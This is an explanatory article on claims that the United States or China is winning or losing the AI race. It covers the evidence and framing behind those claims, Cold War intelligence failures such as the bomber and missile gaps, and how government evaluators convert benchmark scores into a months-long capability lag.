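# Claims that a country is losing the AI race: the evidence offered and how it is tested

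## What a claim of losing the AI race asserts

A race claim is a statement that one country is ahead of, behind or overtaking another in a technology. In artificial intelligence (AI), nearly all such claims concern the United States and China. People in Washington use them to argue for both tighter and looser controls on chip exports, for bigger defence budgets and for fewer safety rules. They cite test scores, chip counts, power stations, published papers, government plans, cases of theft and military programmes. Some of this evidence is good, and the weak point is usually the inference from it to the conclusion that a country is losing.

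Most of the claims are ultimately about *models*, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train a model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on a huge number of examples. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given date, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The leading American developers mostly keep their parameters secret and sell access to their models, while many Chinese developers release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, so a developer can gain some of a rival model's abilities without seeing its parameters.

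### Three claims, taken apart

In November 2025 Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". According to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks*, Huang gave lower energy costs and looser regulation as reasons. Hours later Nvidia released a statement in which Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind America". The first remark is a forecast and the second describes the present, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But in neither did Huang specify what China is behind in now and will lead in later.

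A year later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a different claim in a joint report on Chinese AI models. It found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, and that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance customers want. The chairmen compared this to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it then took years and billions of dollars.

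A third claim comes from Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) put American systems at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. The paper argued that the US government could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in its chip controls and stopping distillation, and that otherwise China could catch up.

| | Huang, in Quartz | House Homeland Security Committee | Anthropic |
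|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes | The US and China | American and Chinese suppliers of open-weight models | The US and its allies against labs under the Chinese Communist Party |
| What is compared | Not stated | Use, price and performance of open-weight models | Model capability above all, then adoption, worldwide distribution and political stability |
| Who leads now | The US, barely | China, in this product | The US |
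| How the gap moves | China will overtake | Chinese models are spreading | Policy decides |
| What losing brings | Not stated | Dependence that is slow and costly to undo | Authoritarian governments shape AI's rules and gain tools of repression and war |

The committee's claim could be right even if the United States kept the best models in the world, because the claim depends on how much models are used. The committee describes the Chinese models as "near-frontier". It also concedes that much of their use is hard to track, which makes the claim harder to test.

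Many claims have empty cells like Huang's. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, and Senator Jim Banks spoke of a "moral race" (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). In a newsletter essay, *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks of such statements which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, and how long it will last. A claim with an empty cell may still be true, but nobody can test it until someone fills the cell, and worried listeners will tend to fill it with the worst case.

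### What "ahead" can measure

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the narrowing itself is not in dispute. The Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July, shortly after its release.

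Later the same month, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, put the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. That month's estimates of the American lead were therefore 3 percent, a few months, and a factor of nine. These figures can all be correct because they measure different things in different units. Speakers will cite the 3 percent to cause alarm or the factor of nine to reassure.

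Comparing countries by AI adoption produces yet another ranking. *China narrows America's AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint* (Compton, 2026) reports a warning from Keith Krach, a former State Department official, who grants that the United States still leads but bases his warning on Huawei's expansion abroad. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, says Chinese policy is to get good-enough AI into as much of industry as possible. By that standard, a few weeks at the top of a benchmark table are, in his words, "almost meaningless".

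Military strength depends on what armed forces have put into service. An army that widely uses a year-old model may gain more from AI than a rival whose better model is still in a company's data centre. Outsiders also find it hard to check what is in service. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that even with missiles, Americans wrongly believed around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead (the "missile gap").

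One person can hold several of these views at once. A month after predicting China's victory, Huang told an audience that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in chips while Chinese energy capacity was growing "straight up" and America's was roughly flat, as Fortune (2025) reported. Naming a single winner from these comparisons requires weighing chips against electricity, and Huang did not say how to do that. Tarun Chhabra (2025), by contrast, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant factor within American control. Anthropic ranks model capability first but reasonably allows that China could outweigh a deficit there by adopting slightly weaker systems faster, which means that a lead in capability does not by itself settle who is winning.

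### Framing, inflation and emergency

In his remark, Bessent ranks a rival's progress above everything else that might go wrong with AI. This is *threat framing*, which means presenting a subject chiefly as a danger from an adversary. Such a frame can be apt, but it steers attention, and an official who thinks first about the rival will look for ways to counter it.

*Threat inflation* is a stronger charge. Political scientists, including Chaim Kaufmann and later Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, use the term for presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. A critic therefore has to show that the claim went beyond the evidence available when it was made. Whether the threat later proves real does not settle this, and neither does the speaker's motive, since a chip seller who benefits from alarm may still have the facts right.

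The same test applies to complacent claims that a country is winning. Donald Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, has written "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." There is decent evidence for the first half. The second half is a forecast with no time frame, measure or stated grounds, and it deserves the same treatment as Huang's forecast.

*Securitization*, a term from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a security emergency. Someone with standing declares that something people value will not survive unless the state acts. If the audience agrees, measures that would normally face a long argument over costs become acceptable. The theory is about whether the audience accepts the emergency, which may be real or imaginary. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, put the idea bluntly in Transformer's *How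 Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### From the 2017 plan to the 2025 Action Plan

Transformer dates American fears of losing the AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, judged the United States insufficiently prepared and wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." Much of that sentence concerns what China might do later, because plans and resources are not capabilities. The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI firms, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022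 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and the machines that make them.

ChatGPT appeared a month later, and the object of the race changed. Officials began to worry about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence* would go far beyond that. According to Transformer, three ideas spread together through policy circles: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would hold a lasting advantage. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a clear example of what securitization theory means by a declaration when he wrote that in the race to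 AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take this line as the essence of the view.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and in July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), traces how the race became the justification for deregulation. The Action Plan sets global dominance as the goal, likens the contest to the space race, and calls for removing barriers to innovation and cutting red tape. It measures success by the size of a country's "AI ecosystem", on the theory that whoever has the largest will set the world's standards.

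The race that Trump officials described was no longer a race to AGI. Several of them doubted that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world running on American technology instead of Chinese. The two definitions of winning lead to nearly opposite policies on chip exports. Selling a chip to China helps a rival if winning means building AGI first, but it helps the United States if winning means having the most users. Both sides in an argument over export controls may say "win the race", which makes it hard to see that they disagree about what winning means.

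### Whether the race has a finish line

Arbel and Tokson think there is a more basic problem than measurement, which is that nothing would end an AI race the way the Moon landing ended the space race. The day after one lab releases the best model, its rivals are still at work. A country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and monitoring it forever, or by threatening annihilation credibly enough to force submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that if officials mean this by winning, they should say so openly.

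They add that knowledge spreads to competitors. Google researchers published the transformer, the design that modern language models build on, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. The secrecy did not help much, because the release showed competitors that the approach worked, which was the expensive thing to find out. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. On this account, a leader who speeds up also speeds up the followers.

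The professors acknowledge that the West has held its lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips. They argue that those leads rest on factories, capital and hands-on skill, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, product access and the hiring of researchers. This only partly answers the objection, because frontier models run on chips that need that kind of lithography. To the extent that compute limits progress, part of the AI lead depends on one of the technologies that spread least easily.

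In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another explanation for why competitors matched o1. He drew on the *scaling laws*, the finding that results improve smoothly with more training compute. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, one that costs $10 million 40%, and one that costs $100 million 60%, so each further 20 percentage points requires ten times the spending. The new reasoning training was still at the low-cost end of its curve, so several companies could afford to match o1. Amodei expected this to stop soon, but eighteen months later Kimi K3 ranked third in the world. Anthropic attributes such closeness to talent, distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Even if that is right, it means that leaks have so far been enough to keep a follower within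 months of the leader.

### The case for a lasting lead

The best reply is that the past may be a poor guide, because AI is starting to do AI research. In *recursive self-improvement*, a system helps build a better successor, which is then better at the next round of research. Amodei argued in the same 2025 essay that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way, if export controls kept China from getting millions of chips. Anthropic adds that more compute lets a lab run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that this cycle speeds up as models take over more of the research.

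How much a head start helps the leader depends on how capability grows. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If the doublings speed up, taking six months, then three, then six weeks, the leader gets through more and more of them in the six months that separate the labs. The follower then falls further behind in capability while remaining six months behind in time.

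The leader could also do research faster. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's compute advantage of about 3.5 to 1 over a Chinese counterpart might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, with no leaks, the lead would grow each year by nearly eleven months of the follower's work. But Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or copy methods overnight, and says that the labs are not on course to keep a state's spies out.

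Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth will be fast enough. Returns on compute diminish, as Amodei's figures illustrate, and self-improving software would still have to wait for hardware and electricity. They expect followers to catch up soon after the followers' systems also start improving themselves. They published in May 2026. By September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was playing a growing part in building its successors. That makes it much harder to treat self-improvement as hypothetical, but it does not show that the doublings will keep speeding up or that the leader will keep the gain. Amodei concluded that companies should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, but still insists that authoritarian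 states must not build AI first.

A lead in AI, even a widening one, matters only if it produces some further advantage. It might become a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority, technological and otherwise, to "achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a defined goal, that nobody speaks of a "GDP race", and that such domination is the only plausible goal for a race in AI. Supposedly, AI would automate labour, which would lead to a vastly larger economy and better technology, and then to military supremacy. Each of these steps can be challenged. Graylin argues that new knowledge requires physical experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so even very advanced AI might fail to disarm them.

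It is possible to establish who leads today, and whether the gap is closing, without deciding whether self-improvement leads to domination. The consequences of losing often depend on that question, as does the choice of what to compare. If self-improvement does lead to domination, the capability of the best model and the compute behind it matter most, and a lead of a few months matters a great deal. If it does not, those months matter about as much as they would in any other industry, and price and adoption become more important. The House committee's claim depends little on this dispute. It depends on how hard it is to replace a Chinese model once it is in use, and the professors' remark that customers swap models freely counts against the comparison with Huawei.

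The policy that people draw from race claims is more open to challenge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the reasoning for racing as a game with illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. The 0 represents life under a rival with a decisive advantage. If a country that held back could catch up later, its payoff might be 2.5 instead. Holding back would then be the better response to a rival that races, so racing would no longer be the best choice in every case. The game also assumes that the rival has the same goal, but Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

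## Earlier claims of a lost technology race and how they turned out

Critics of AI race claims often compare them to the missile gap of around 1960, which was one of several such alarms. The American government has since declassified many of its Cold War forecasts, so anyone can compare them with what the Soviet Union built. The most authoritative were the National Intelligence Estimates, in which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the military services and the State Department tried to agree on a judgment and put their disagreements in footnotes.

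### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union was building more intercontinental bombers than the United States. The estimates of 1955 to 1957 projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

Much of the alarm came from an air show on 13 July 1955, when American attachés in Moscow saw ten of the new Bison bombers fly past, then nine, then another nine. Air Force analysts assumed that about as many more were on the ground. In the best-known version of the story, the Soviets tricked them by flying the same planes past repeatedly. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says the same ten aircraft appear to have flown by in different formations, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) says ten aircraft passed six times. But Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating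 the Iron Curtain*, treats the trick as unconfirmed later speculation.

Besides the flypast, the forecasts relied on assumptions about Soviet production and aims. Analysts worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory from captured German photographs, assumed two shifts of workers who would speed up with practice, and added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. American studies suggested that a full attack on the United States would take about 500 bombers. The analysts assumed Moscow wanted to be able to launch such an attack, so a forecast of about 500 seemed right.

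The Air Force had the most to gain, since a large Soviet bomber fleet would justify a large American one. Its supporters had wanted more aircraft well before the air show. In 1948 a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought wise.

CIA economists found the flaw in the forecast by checking the bombers' tail numbers, which ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This meant the factory was building in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force reasonably objected that the sample was small. Then in July 1956 the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The Air Force had estimated that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, but C&E Museum's *Metz, France* records that the photographs showed none at any of the bases. By 1958 the forecasts had come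 down. The Soviet Union never fielded more than about 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 used as tankers.

The same estimates were much too low for shorter-range bombers. Until early 1957 analysts expected the Soviet force of medium jet bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. Garthoff blames *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that a rival has the same priorities as oneself. American planners cared most about weapons that could reach the other superpower, whereas Soviet planners also faced NATO forces close to their borders. Much of the Soviet build-up was for a war in Europe and Asia.

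### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The next month the Gaither Committee, a group of outside advisers, warned President Eisenhower that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on their bases. According to an intelligence estimate that December, the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

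Kaplan found no solid evidence for the figure of 500, which Air Force analysts had carried over to missiles from the old bomber estimate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the figure more believable by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June presented his claim as fact.

By the summer of 1958 the CIA knew of only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, was sure the agency had missed some. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so the count of six tests and the forecast of 100 missiles could not both be right. Lanphier and Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, took this argument to the CIA's director. Lanphier was right that the two figures conflicted, but a search found no missing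 tests, and the forecast turned out to be wrong.

Claims of a missile gap helped Convair, which stood to sell more missiles, and the Air Force, which stood to own more. John Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Khrushchev also gained, because the bluff made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. Eisenhower had ordered an inquiry into what became of the earlier bomber gap and distrusted the missile gap too, but he could not fully explain why without revealing the U-2 spy plane. Most of his critics in the Senate saw only the Air Force's figures, as did analysts at RAND, a research institute that the Air Force funded. The analysts tested their conclusions against 150 Soviet missiles, which they thought was a cautious figure, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

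By February 1960 the official forecast had fallen a long way and was still far too high. Bird and Bird include a CIA history that sets it against the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

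In August 1960 the US Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 ICBMs by mid-1961. Few people at the CIA took this estimate seriously, partly because both services competed with the Air Force for money and so had a motive to guess low. Their estimate was still the closest to the actual number.

The CIA analyst Roland Inlow calculated that 500 Soviet missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, but he could find no trace of them. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. Inlow took the lack of evidence as a sign that the missiles were not there. The Air Force argued that the searchers were missing critical evidence, and intelligence officers at its bomber command claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries.

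Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the gap was a hoax. His report was not enough to settle the matter by itself, but over the summer satellites photographed much more of the country. The estimate of Soviet missile launchers fell from 50–100 in June to 10–25 in September, and the true number was four. The United States was ahead by then, and probably had been since 1959.

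Whether this was threat inflation depends on the date. In 1957 the estimators knew of two alarming launches and little else, so a high figure was a defensible guess. By 1960 there had been few tests and nobody had found a base, so the Air Force's forecast went well beyond the evidence.

After 1961 the estimates became too low. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, because they thought Moscow wanted only enough to deter an attack. The actual number was 1,371, and even the Air Force, which dissented, had expected no more than 900.

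### Team B

Critics had good reason to complain about those low forecasts. In 1976 a presidential advisory board that thought the estimates too mild persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let a group of outsiders, who became known as Team B, re-read the secret evidence. Their report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers deliberately chose people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. It argues that the official estimates consistently underrated Soviet programmes. The panel believed that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

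The panel had no new intelligence. It argued that the CIA relied too much on "hard data" from satellites and sensors and too little on Soviet doctrine. The criticism had some merit, since nobody can tell from a photograph of a missile what its owner intends to do with it. But it also let the panel discount a lack of evidence. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and according to Garthoff, the panel found this ominous.

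Opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, gained the most. A critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* calls the exercise the intellectual foundation of the arms build-up under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Garthoff thinks the exercise had little direct effect on later estimates.

The dispute was about intentions, which no single photograph could settle. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated and declined to judge whose estimates were correct. But some of the panel's predictions could be checked. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and it had 235. The panel also denied that the Soviet economy was holding back military growth, but in 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet defence spending had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, at most half the rate they had previously estimated.

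Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong. He had worked on earlier estimates and helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, which may have influenced his verdict but does not affect the Backfire figure. The CIA's review of the panel's work, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supports much of the criticism, especially the complaint that analysts made too little effort to understand Soviet motives, but calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints excerpts, contends that some of the faults Team B named still distort American assessments of adversaries.

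### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedent in AI involved a US ally, Japan. In 1982 its trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would run many processors in parallel, draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take the lead in computing from the United States.

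The evidence was Japan's plan for a fifth-generation computer and its firms' record in memory chips, where they had just overtaken American firms. That record made the plan easy to believe, but there was no fifth-generation machine to examine. American computer scientists benefited from the alarm. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. It aimed to build a self-driving military vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Feigenbaum had also co-founded a company that sold *expert systems*, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists and were then the most fashionable kind of AI.

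By its 1992 deadline, the Japanese project had produced working parallel computers, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them because ordinary processors had improved so quickly. The ministry gave the software away. The American programme also missed its most ambitious goals, and today's AI grew mainly out of neural networks, which were not the main focus of either programme. Nobody had said what number would show that Japan was winning, so the forecast can't be checked against any figure, except perhaps the project's negligible sales.

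The failure of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project is a weaker guide to China than it looks. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were extrapolating from a plan, whereas people can download Chinese models today and test them. The project's failure also does not show that worry about Japanese industry in general was foolish, since Japan's lead in memory chips was real.

### The Soviet bomb and Sputnik

Judgments that a country had a safe lead have been just as badly wrong. In July 1949 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. This estimate rested largely on guesses about Soviet uranium supplies and industrial skill, and it suited a government that was holding down defence spending. The Soviets, helped by spies who had passed on the American design, tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before the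 earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one. Within days of the test an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, which settled the question for most officials. Yet on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, the CIA issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Even radioactive dust from the Soviet test did not convince everyone. According to Kaplan, Keith Brewer, who headed naval intelligence and had worked on the American bomb, could not believe for many years that the Soviets had managed to build one. The Navy went on to estimate that they had only about a fifth as much bomb material as other agencies estimated. Its habit of estimating low badly misled it about the bomb, though its later low estimate of Soviet missiles was close.

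Sputnik surprised the public more than it surprised the government. Moscow had announced that it planned to launch a satellite, and since 1954 American estimates had put the first operational Soviet ICBM in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota" and, as Arms Control Wonk recounts, quickly became much less popular. The estimators then moved the date up to 1958 or 1959, which was too early. The Soviets were first to test an ICBM and first into orbit, but it was a mistake to infer from this that they would soon have hundreds of missiles ready to fire. Schools, students and weapons makers gained from the shock, as Washington paid for new science programmes, financial aid and about a dozen strategic weapons projects.

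### Why these cases give no base rate

The four false alarms and one or two nasty surprises described here don't show that race claims are usually wrong, because these cases are famous for being dramatic and are not a random sample. Garthoff also lists nine lesser errors in the estimates of the 1950s, on matters such as submarines, manpower and uranium. Five were too high and four too low, none had much influence on policy, and few people remember any of them. Correct forecasts are even less well known. In March 1963, for example, the agencies predicted that the Soviet force of medium-range missiles would level off at 700 to 750 launchers, and it reached 709.

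The famous cases are not independent of each other either, since a forecast of 500 bombers became a forecast of 500 missiles. A warning can also change the outcome. If a country responds to a forecast by arming or negotiating a treaty, its rival may build more or less than it otherwise would have, so a reasonable forecast may look wrong.

An internal CIA review from 1989, which Garthoff summarises, is the closest thing to a fair sample because it covered all the annual estimates of Soviet strategic forces from 1974 to 1986, not just the ones people remembered. Every estimate overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise. Of 17 new or improved weapons, the estimators overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated only one. Team B had attacked some of these estimates for being too mild.

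That is good evidence of a bias, but only for one rival, one class of weapon and one period. A decade earlier, the forecasts of missile numbers had been far too low. Garthoff attributes the tendency to overestimate partly to a belief that overestimating was the prudent error, since it would only cost money, while underestimating the threat could mean defeat. Analysts of Chinese AI may well overestimate for the same reason, but that needs to be shown.

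### What in AI can be counted

Photographs of airfields and launch sites settled the arguments over bombers and missiles, and a dust sample settled most of the argument over the Soviet bomb. Arguments about Soviet intentions went on for decades, and Garthoff thinks nobody can fully resolve them even now.

AI is harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues say, but parts of it can be counted or tested. Chips and the data centres that house them are physical objects, though counting chips is much more complicated than counting launchers because chips differ so much in power. Released models are in one respect easier to assess than Soviet missiles were. Before satellites, American analysts had to infer a missile's size and weight from radar and radio signals, while anyone can run an open-weight model on problems they choose.

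Claims about unreleased models are hard to test. Inlow's method of working out what a large programme would require, and then looking for it, should still work for a big secret data centre, which needs buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. As in 1961, finding nothing would mean little unless the search had covered most of the possible sites. But a lab that finds a better way to train models on its existing chips doesn't need to build anything a satellite could photograph.

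## Comparing models: how a lead is measured in months

Anyone can run a released model on a test, and people who make race claims often convert the results into time. Estimates in 2026 put China eight months, six months or a couple of weeks behind. To get such a figure, an evaluator combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single index score, then finds when the leading country first had a model with that score. Each step involves choices. For one Chinese model in July 2026, changing only the index moved the estimate from under two months to about five.

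### From many scores to one number

A plain average of benchmark scores is a poor measure of capability. Going from 5% to 10% on a very hard test may take more progress than going from 60% to 90% on an easy one, and models have rarely all taken the same tests. Exam designers had similar trouble comparing students, and developed *item response theory*, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time.

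The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses this method with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) assumed that a model solves a task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of all the models on all the tasks.

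The formula implies that a model's odds of solving a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities θ. CAISI converts θ into points, as chess ratings do, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by ten and 200 points by about three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)).

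With 14 times the odds of success, GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time where V4 Pro solves it half the time, and about 61% of the time where V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time. This does not make it 14 times as good or 14 times as likely to succeed. The ratio is also approximate, because CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio could be from about 11 to 18.

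A bigger worry is the assumption that a single number, θ, can describe a model. A model that is very good at mathematics and bad at hacking, as V4 Pro roughly is, will get a middling θ that understates its skill at mathematics and overstates its skill at hacking.

### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. It chose the benchmarks before it had the results, and gave the models equal computing budgets and the same supporting software. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, and includes Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as a second American model.

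| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
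| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Overall points | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the first three benchmarks and by at most seven on the other six. (Even on the hacking test, 71% against 32% is only about five times the odds. The factor of 14 applies to a single task, and averaging shrinks it because both models solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest.)

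Two of the three bad results came from *held-out* benchmarks, whose tasks are private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI wrote PortBench itself, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. DeepSeek's model may have done better on the public tests because it had seen the answers. But V4 Pro did just as badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI does not class as held-out, although it estimated that score from a sample of the tasks. Another possible explanation is that the public mathematics tests are close to *saturated*, meaning that the best models score so near 100% that a better one has little room to stand out. CAISI's results fit either explanation, or some of both.

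On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, so the lag on those benchmarks was about two months rather than eight.

CAISI's choice of benchmarks deserves more trust, because a developer can leave out whatever makes its product look bad. But even a list fixed in advance may not be neutral. CAISI weights the five fields equally, although abstract reasoning and hacking have only one benchmark each and mathematics has three, so the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst carry half the weight of the nine. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics and science would have found a much smaller gap in the same results.

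Anyone can rerun the public benchmarks on V4 Pro because it is an open-weight model, but outsiders cannot check the private tests. PortBench's tasks were secret, and CAISI had only promised to describe them in detail later. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders check them, but it would also let developers train on them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and objects that its chart shows the gap widening while a private firm's index shows it roughly constant. That is a fair reason to distrust CAISI's trend but a weaker reason to distrust the scores, because the puzzles came from the ARC Prize Foundation and V4 Pro did about as badly on them as on CAISI's own test.

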